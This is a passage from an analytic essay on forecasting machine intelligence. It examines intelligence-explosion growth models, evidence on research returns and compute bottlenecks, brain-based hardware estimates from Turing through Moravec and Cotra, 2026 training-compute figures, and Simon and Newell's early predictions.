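Good's words describe all three columns equally well, since in each one better machines go on designing better machines. Good gives no reason to choose 0.7 over 1.3. Once machines far outnumber people, Solomonoff's equations behave like the case λ = 1 and β = 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If each generation takes the same time, Chalmers's steady 10 per cent gains produce the exponential growth of the middle column.

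Even with β at 1.3, capability rises a thousandfold in thirty years. With these exponents, A grows without limit, so anyone who believes machine ability has a ceiling needs a different equation.

At β = 0.7, the equation reaches infinity after about 64 months. Ord points out that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous, when in practice an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. He calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and proves that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Generations lasting 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on fit into two years, but generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't fit into any finite period, so growth can't become infinite in finite time however large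 the gain per generation.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, which makes infinite growth implausible. Growth could still be very fast, because capability could roughly square with each generation even if generations stayed the same length. In Fermi's reactor, delayed neutrons similarly slowed the chain reaction without stopping it.

Ord also cautions that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but a million copies of an average researcher may never do what one much better researcher would. He regards the model as a lower bound, since AI could work on its intelligence as well as its efficiency.

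### Measuring the returns to AI research

Recent estimates mostly imply that successive doublings get shorter. Economists often combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, and growth accelerates when r is above 1. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the equation would reach infinity in about nine years if r = 1.2 and in about three and a half years if r = 1.9.

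These figures come from limited data, and some estimates in this field have very wide ranges. *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the explosion argument by Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought and a co-author, uses earlier estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho. A reader of the draft noticed that it gave the bottom of one 90 per cent range as 0.082 instead of 0.82. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, includes both growth that slows down and growth that speeds up dramatically.

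The same reader disputed the usual model's assumption that doubling the number of copies of an AI researcher doubles the labour, because identical copies lack the different ideas and training that new people bring. Davidson's co-author replied that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, while a company has to take less able people as it hires more of them. The reader accepted that a few copies might raise output in proportion, but answered that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share her blind spots, and that science needs people who disagree. Solomonoff had been more optimistic than either of them in 1985, arguing that doubling a machine's capacity would more than double its scientific output. Nobody has run a laboratory of AI copies long enough to settle this, and the answer could determine whether r is above or below 1.

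Estimates of r also come from a period when people did most of the research. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's example of Turing applies here, though less strongly, because several years of data are better evidence than one anecdote. A measured r of 1.5 describes returns over the range that researchers have already covered. Predicting a thousandfold gain requires assuming that returns stay high enough for ten more doublings.

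### Whether scarce computing power would stop it

In the simple equation, extra thinking can still speed up research when computing power is fixed. That may be wrong, because AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one research input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by thinking harder, for instance by choosing their experiments better. If σ is below 1, additional thinking helps less and less unless computing power also grows.

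In Whitfill and Wu's model, when σ is above 1, an explosion again requires λ to be larger than β. When σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. They find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during this time, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their basic model gives σ = 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace computing power. But the largest AI models also grew, so an experiment at that scale needed more computing power every year. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, their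 estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the theory, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data are not enough to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of large experiments is constant, although the second model is supposed to measure the effect of that number. The high estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of this check as similar, but the estimate falls from above 1 to below it, although the margin of error still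 includes values above 1.

Later papers have divided the problem further without settling it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for shortages of human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running AI systems. Any of these could weaken the link from better AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates cheaper AI labour from AI that can do more kinds of task. In its model, research needs many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so if only people can do some of them, cheaper AI for the rest helps less and less. More capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so even a favourable result would not answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

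*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. It concludes that the productivity gains from automated AI research are not yet large enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that self-improving machines would then become many times more intelligent in a short time. He argues that such an unusual claim starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence, which its defenders have not provided. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

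He draws much of his evidence from fields where research has become less productive. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that this happened because researchers solve the easy problems first. Cleverer researchers would face the same hard problems that remained.

This is a good argument that β is above zero, but an explosion can still happen if it is. In the table, ideas get harder to find at β = 0.7 and growth still accelerates, because each advance also supplies more researchers, whereas drug companies don't get a larger workforce every time they discover a drug. Thorstad notes that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, but replies that even a small decline becomes large over many cycles. That follows if better AI doesn't increase the supply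 of research labour fast enough to compensate, which again depends on whether λ is larger than β.

His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer with this equation. If nine tenths of a process can be made infinitely fast and the remaining tenth cannot change, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and some physical limits are close, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But AI research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year. That may be enough for much of what worries people about an explosion, even though the speedup is finite.

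*Rebooting the singularity* makes a similar reply. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad criticizes the strong version, which predicts sustained growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His criticism can be correct and still give little reassurance if the weak version is true.

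Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, where exponentially more computing power has brought at best linear gains. The transistor count of the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

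For chess and Go, this evidence depends heavily on the scale. Both games use a rating scale on which a fixed lead in points always gives the same chance of winning, so a linear rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The growth equation partly avoids this difficulty by measuring how much research labour a computer can supply, but that leaves open whether more labour ever produces greater intelligence.

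Thorstad takes a warning from demography. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the history of world population, which had been growing faster and faster, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Instead growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord accepts that every such curve eventually fails, but replies that it can still be a good guide over a large range before then. Nobody knows how large that range is for AI.

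### Multiplying the premises

A reader who finds each of Chalmers's premises likely may still be too confident in his conclusion. If each has a probability of 0.8, all three hold with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

Chalmers gave no such figures, but the calculation shows how three premises that are each fairly likely can have little better than an even chance of all being true. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the probability of a premise given that the earlier premises are true.

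People often forget to estimate each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplying many stages then gives too low an answer. Someone who today doubts that machines could ever improve on human intelligence might doubt it much less after seeing one match it. If the first premise stays at 0.8 but the other two rise to 0.9 once the first has come true, the product is 0.65. A critic can also lower the product by splitting one step into many and giving each a probability slightly below 1.

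The product also leaves out other routes to the same conclusion. Chalmers mentions that people might enhance their own brains and go on from there, or that a machine below human level might be good enough at improving itself to start the process. If some such route would work in 20 per cent of the cases where the main argument fails, 0.65 becomes 0.72. The product can just as easily be too high, because any necessary premise the author overlooks, as Good overlooked several, is in effect given a probability of 1.

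### Allowing for a wrong model

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed another correction in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were mainly interested in arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely, where a mistake in the argument can be much more probable than the disaster it rules out. The same formula works for any forecast:

P(event) = P(event if the model is right) × P(model is right) + P(event if the model is wrong) × P(model is wrong)

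Suppose that a model gives an intelligence explosion a 90 per cent chance, that a reader trusts the model at 50 per cent, and that without it the reader would put the chance at 20 per cent. The result is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

Even if the model put the probability of an explosion at 100 per cent, the reader's overall estimate would rise only to 60 per cent. Raising the reader's trust in the model from 50 to 80 per cent would instead bring the estimate to 76 per cent. A modeller who wants to change such a reader's mind should therefore spend less time refining the 90 per cent figure and more time testing whether the equation describes AI research at all.

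The growth equation needs this correction more than most models because, with fixed exponents, it always gives a definite answer. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates without end, and the equation assigns no probability to a ceiling, a shortage of computers or a ban. The reader has to use judgement to allow for those possibilities, both in deciding how much to trust the model and in setting the 20 per cent.

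## Rough estimates from brains, programmers and hardware trends

The growth equations don't give a starting date, so Solomonoff estimated one by guessing what hardware as powerful as a brain cost in 1985 and assuming that prices would fall. People had been using versions of this method since 1950. The forecaster estimates a quantity in the brain, such as storage, neurons or operations per second, and decides how much of it a machine would need. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, meant to be right to within a factor of about ten. The forecaster then uses the price per unit to calculate the machine's cost, and gets a date by trend extrapolation, which here means extending the measured fall in prices into the future.

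Anybody can check these sums, but they can't show that somebody will know how to make the hardware think once it exists. A forecast of machine intelligence has to assume that as well.

### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing reported that estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he leaned towards the low end. He believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of it, and that most of the rest probably holds visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to do well in his conversation test, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10⁹. Engineers could already have built a store of 10⁷ digits, a hundredth of his figure for the test.

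His figure is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain and a millionth of the highest. He had no measurement of how much storage a conversation takes, so his reduction for vision is a guess.

Turing thought that computers were probably fast enough already, because some of their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This compares one part with one cell, but a brain has billions of cells working in parallel. Good later estimated that the cortex has about five billion neurons. If only one in a thousand is active at any moment, that is still five million at once, and a machine that does one thing at a time, a thousand times faster than a neuron, would be 5,000 times too slow. Good inferred from a similar comparison that the machine would have to do a great many things in parallel.

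That left the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 = 1.1 × 10⁹

Turing estimated that about sixty workers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, could produce the required billion digits in fifty years. The arithmetic is correct if each works about 333 days a year. At 230 days a year, the job would take nearly ninety people. Turing also assumed that none of the work would be discarded.

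Turing's estimate assumes that people must write the entire contents of the store by hand, that the work of sixty programmers will fit together and, above all, that they know what to write. These assumptions are more serious problems than the omission of discarded work. Turing wrote a thousand digits a day on programs he understood, but nobody understood how to write this one, so his speed was a poor guide to how long it would take.

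Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. As a first approximation, he assumed educating the machine would take as much work as educating a child.

If this works, nobody has to write a billion digits, and the estimate of sixty programmers no longer applies. But the experimenter has to find a child program that can learn, and Turing did not expect to find a good one at the first attempt. He compared the search with evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to correct it. He did not estimate how many attempts it would take. He had taught one such machine "a few things", but he considered his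 method too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

One of Turing's rough estimates about teaching holds up better. If a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the pupil can't receive more binary digits of information than the number of rewards and punishments. Conveying 10⁹ binary digits at one a second would take about 32 years without a break. Turing concluded that the teacher needs other channels, such as a language for giving orders. The argument doesn't depend on how the machine works, because it only rules out a method that is too slow for any design.

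Ahead of Turing's forecast, supercomputers had a billion bytes of memory by 1990, eight times what he had asked for, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. However, nobody had a program that could pass for a person.

### Good's ten-dollar neurons

Good wrote that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might be enough to simulate a whole brain. That would buy ten billion neurons, twice his figure for the cortex. Moravec's paper gives the brain 100 billion neurons, which would raise the cost to a trillion dollars at the same price per neuron.

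Good did not explain how he arrived at ten dollars. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that a transistor cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. On that trend, ten dollars bought about sixty transistors in 1964, when Good finished revising his paper. Good believed that each neuron had thousands of synapses, the connections through which it receives signals, and he had heard one estimate of 300,000. Sixty transistors seem too few for that many synapses. But the price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold each decade, so an estimate that was a hundred times too low in 1964 would have been about right by 1974.

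Good's budget was far too small for the artificial brain he had priced. He expected builders to raise at most about a thousandth of what Keynes had been worth to the world, or £10⁸. At the exchange rate of the time that was $280 million, enough for 28 million artificial neurons, or about 0.3 per cent of the brain. Good pointed out that neurons are unreliable, so a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain performs. But to fit the budget, the machine would have to be about 350 times cheaper than his estimate, and he gave no reason to expect so large a saving.

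Good put the machine's value at a million times Keynes's, or £10¹⁷, so even a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of success would justify the spending. A widely used online transcription of Good's paper prints this chance as "108", followed by a note to check the superscript. No probability can be as high as 10⁸, so the exponent must have lost a minus sign. It may also have the wrong digit, since Good's own figures give 10⁻⁹. Anyone quoting the number should check the original printing, although a chance of 10⁻⁸ would also justify the spending.

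The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the value assigned to the machine. £10¹⁷ was more than a hundred thousand times what the world produced in a year, so the figure makes sense only if it includes the value of the human race's survival, as Good intended. With a prize that large, the calculation would justify spending £100 million on almost any design, including designs that contradict each other, so it can't help anyone choose what to build.

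### Moravec's retina

Moravec based his comparison on the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers had learned to imitate. By his account, a human retina detects edges and movements at a million points in an image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

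or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The first half of this estimate rests on working programs, which Turing and Good did not have. The second half is less secure because it depends on how the retina is scaled up to the brain. Moravec scaled by volume, but his paper also gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. Moravec later explained that he had switched from counting neurons to measuring volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. It is uncertain whether larger neurons do proportionately more computing.

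Moravec's total allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind "very efficient programs" that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does. People had written such programs for the retina, but it was one of the few parts of the nervous system they could program at the time. They didn't know what the programs should do for most of the brain.

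Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had independently measured that fraction. If the brain estimate had been a hundred times higher, one part in 3,000 would have sounded equally plausible, so the check does little to support the estimate.

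To estimate a date, Moravec asked when enough computing power to match a brain would cost $1,000. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but he didn't think anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Bowden had raised the same objection. Computing power had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and it seemed to be doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s. If that pace continued, the price of matching a brain would fall to $1,000 in the 2020s.

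Moravec's supercomputers provided roughly 100 MIPS per $1,000 in 1998. From that figure, one can work out when $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a brain's under different assumptions.

| Time for computing power per dollar to double | If a brain is worth 1 million MIPS (by neuron count) | 100 million MIPS (Moravec's figure) | 10 billion MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2011 | 2018 | 2025 |
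| 18 months | 2018 | 2028 | 2038 |
| 24 months | 2025 | 2038 | 2051 |

If computing power doubles every year, even a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the forecast date by less than seven years. This is why Ray Kurzweil, in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, could start from a much higher estimate than Moravec's and reach a similar date. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶, two hundred times Moravec's figure, and still expected a $1,000 computer to match a brain by about 2020.

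The hardware arrived roughly when forecast. By the mid-2020s, graphics cards costing less than $1,000 could perform more than 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second.

### Why Moravec's dates kept moving

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the early 1970s, and in 2004 he described how they had changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | When he expected it |
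|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | About the same | A supercomputer | About twenty years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, and the budget he assumed for a machine to match it shrank by a factor of more than a million. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, but by the 1990s he was forecasting when ordinary shoppers could afford the machine. If prices fall a hundredfold every decade, as in his chart of transistor costs, the higher estimate explains about ten years of the delay and the smaller budget about thirty.

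Moravec's later guess about money was badly wrong. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Moravec's dates depended more on how much people would pay for an artificial mind than on neurons or retinas, which have no bearing on that amount.

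Moravec's forecasts also depended on the premise, stated in *Power and Presence* (1998), that computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. He had some evidence for this from robot vision. A computer of 1 MIPS could track a white line, 100 MIPS could follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS could find objects in a cluttered scene. He acknowledged that "the data fades there". His evidence covers the range from 1 to 10,000 MIPS, and the forecast extends it by another factor of 10,000.

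Programs also improved over those thirty years. Moravec noted that hand-crafted code worked best at 1 MIPS, while at 100 MIPS programs had many parameters, which learning programs adjusted better than people could. Faster hardware made that change possible, but people still had to work out how to make programs learn.

### Testing a trend against a different history

Moravec and Kurzweil both assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper. Moore's law strictly concerns the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year. Moravec's chart of computing power per dollar goes back to 1900, when people calculated by hand or with mechanical machines. The trend has continued through so many changes of technology that it seems unlikely to depend on any one technology.

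Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing such trends with a "counterfactual resiliency check". One imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the trend would still have held. If it plainly wouldn't have, either the trend is partly an accident or some belief about history is wrong. The test can also uncover a hidden premise.

Armstrong and colleagues judge Moore's law favourably because they find it hard to imagine a technological civilization lasting through the past fifty years without computing power following some exponential curve. They allow that the trend may need a free market, which would be a hidden premise. They also count it in the law's favour that nobody agrees on why it works, since this makes it harder to think of something that would have broken it. This is strange support, because people who don't know what keeps a trend going will also struggle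 to imagine what could stop it, however fragile it is.

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" was supposed to explain the pace of biological evolution and of technology as well as the growth of computing. But chance events could have changed the pace of both evolution and technology. A few more meteor impacts or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or billions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have destroyed the European nations before the Renaissance. Believing that one law fixed the timing of evolution and human history means rejecting much of what biologists and historians accept. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the law is almost certainly wrong and works best as a literary device.

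Armstrong and colleagues judge Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns much more favorably as a description of computing alone, where it resembles Moore's law. Most of Kurzweil's predictions need only this narrower version, so they can hold even if the broader one fails. Armstrong and colleagues also had volunteers score his predictions for 2009, with mixed results.

Even when a trend passes the test, the test covers only the past, so it can't show that chips will keep improving once their parts approach the size of atoms. Moravec had a partial answer. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers gave detailed reasons why progress was about to end, and it sped up instead. The same worries returned in 1996. This history is a good reason to be wary of the next such warning, but every trend of this kind eventually ends. Even if Moore's law were certain to hold, the test wouldn't show whether a fast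 enough computer can think.

### Biological anchors

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Modern AI systems also have to learn, and developers measure the computation this takes as the total number of operations used in training. Moravec recognized the difference and suggested that computers in a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside robots, would do the learning and then copy the results into each robot. But he forecast only when the robot's computer would arrive, not when there would be a method for training it.

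Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made training the centre of the calculation in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One of Cotra's anchors is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, this comes to

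10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than people. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Other anchors combined the size of the brain or the genome with what researchers knew about training neural networks. She gave each anchor a weight and added forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms. The result was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

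This is much better than a single number and a single date, because a critic can change one input and see how the forecast changes. But the anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and the weights that combine them are expert judgement. The amount of computing that evolution used also makes more sense as a generous upper limit than as an estimate. Engineers who know what they are looking for should need less than blind selection did, though nobody can calculate how much less.

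Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI programs use computing so differently that the amount one needs reveals little about the other. He compared the approach to reasoning that a brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level AI should arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Yudkowsky also thought that the computing needed for AI falls as researchers learn more. He mentioned Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away, as Cotra's median did.

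The wattage example is unfair in one respect, because more computing has repeatedly made AI systems better, while nobody expects using more electricity for its own sake to improve them. Yudkowsky's point about knowledge is much stronger, because knowledge is an input that could make the forecast badly wrong even if every biological figure is right.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two or three years. In 2022 she moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had written a long review of the original report, published a retrospective in early 2026. He thought the report had been right about much of what its critics disputed, but that a date around 2050 was no longer plausible. He attributed the mistake largely to the slow rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra had assumed.

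Later measurements show how large the effect can be. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many AI tests into a single scale of ability, without assuming anything about how ability depends on training computation. They used this scale to estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. Suppose a task took 10³⁰ operations with the methods of 2020. If the requirement halved every two and a half years, the task would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations six years later. With a sixfold gain every year, it would take about 2 × 10²⁵, which is almost ten thousand times fewer, with the same assumptions about the brain.

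### Training computation in 2026

AI companies usually keep their training computation secret, so outsiders have had to guess at one side of the comparison. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of ability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had generally been too high. The 10²⁶ figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum.

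10²⁶ operations is a hundred times Cotra's raw anchor for a human upbringing and a million billion times less than her anchor for evolution. The comparison with a brain depends on which estimate of the brain's speed one uses. A computer running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 32,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while one running at Kurzweil's rate would take about 160.

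So the models setting records in 2026 fell near the bottom of Cotra's range. She gave the lowest anchor little weight, which looks like a mistake in hindsight. But the comparison doesn't prove the anchor was right. The models can do some things no human can and still fail at others people find easy, so nobody can say exactly which human quantity their training should match. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that the largest may have used more.

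Kaplan's data bear more directly on whether computing determines ability. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its "loss", which is lower when the predictions are better. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the same company's o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the evaluators did not test every model under the same settings, but they show that what developers do after the first stage can change a model's ability a good deal.

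The independent evaluator METR estimates that the text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Measures of what the models can do have not accelerated to match, and researchers don't agree on why. If a direct measure of how well a model has learned to predict text is an uncertain guide to its abilities, an estimate that starts from the number of neurons in a brain must be a weaker one.

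Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits better algorithms with much of the recent growth in ability but still considers computing an important foundation of AI research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a count of the operations in one successful training run leaves out the experiments before it. This helps explain how Anthropic's total spending could grow so quickly while most of its new models stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

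Lawmakers also use training computation as a stand-in for ability. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law SB 53, it described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to 凤凰网, because the higher threshold could miss capable models. Any fixed threshold will have the same problem as long as algorithms improve. If they became six times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about sixteen months.

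### What a hardware estimate can settle

When Moravec began working on computer vision in the early 1970s, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec found that the laboratory's computer could not do even basic stereo vision in real time. It performed about 10⁶ operations per second, and he roughly estimated that a brain performs 10¹². Because the gap was a factor of a million, he had good reason to doubt McCarthy even if his estimate was off by a factor of a thousand.

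Rough estimates are good at showing when a plan falls hopelessly short, as Turing's calculation did for teaching by reward and punishment alone. Moravec's case was less secure because it depended on how efficient people could make their programs. Still, half a century of better algorithms has not produced a human-level mind that runs on a computer from the early 1970s.

McCarthy also had a point. Moravec recorded that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and reached 10 trillion operations per second, which matched his mid-1980s estimate of what a brain needed. Nobody at the time knew how to program those computers to think like a person, and buying another thousand would not have solved that problem.

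## Extrapolating from first successes

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues acknowledged in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the "major obstacle" was that people could not write programs that took full advantage of the computers they had. If they were right, a single working program was better evidence for a forecast than a faster machine. Within two years, a few working programs existed, and Simon and Newell were basing forecasts on them.

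Early forecasters reasoned that because a program could do a little of X, programs would soon do all of X. They assumed, without saying so, that the rest of X was similar to the part already done and that progress would continue at its early pace.

### The Dartmouth summer

Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and others proposed that ten people spend two months of 1956 studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They based the study on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would investigate how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. The proposers forecast that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

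This was a modest forecast, since real progress on any one problem would satisfy it. But the conjecture doesn't support the forecast, because something can be possible in principle and still take a century. The proposers also admitted that their idea about language had "never been very precisely formulated" and that nobody had worked out any examples.

McCarthy expected progress by analogy with an earlier summer study. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987), he recalled hearing about a RAND Corporation study of some defence topic that people considered a success. He also knew several scientists who were interested in intelligent machines from different points of view. It was reasonable to think that bringing them together would help, especially when hardly anybody had worked on the subject full time and nobody knew which problems would be hard. But the analogy holds only if the experts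 already had most of the knowledge they needed and lacked only time together.

The summer was a poor test of that assumption. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what the group had asked for, and almost everyone who came stayed only briefly. McCarthy remembered "no real joint work" and wrote that he and Minsky "had theories". Only Newell, Simon and Shaw, with the Logic Theorist, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, with a program that learned to play checkers, had results from running programs.

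### Simon and Newell's address

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the address with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The audience used mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon told them that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. He said that most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured. Some involve words instead of numbers, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. Others have a vague goal, such as a good school system, and most have no workable procedure. Simon claimed that computers could now begin to solve these problems too, using rules of thumb.

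Simon's evidence, which the blog Conversable Economist reprints at length, was a handful of programs. Besides the Logic Theorist, he cited a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He warned that successful examples were "still very few" and said he could not give the detailed evidence in the speech. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

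| Prediction for 1967 | What Simon could point to in 1957 |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Several computers that knew the rudiments of chess |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | The Logic Theorist, which found proofs of known theorems |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Music by the ILLIAC computer in Illinois, which a "competent judge" found aesthetically interesting |
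| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about what such programs are like | The Logic Theorist again, which its authors used to predict how people solve problems |

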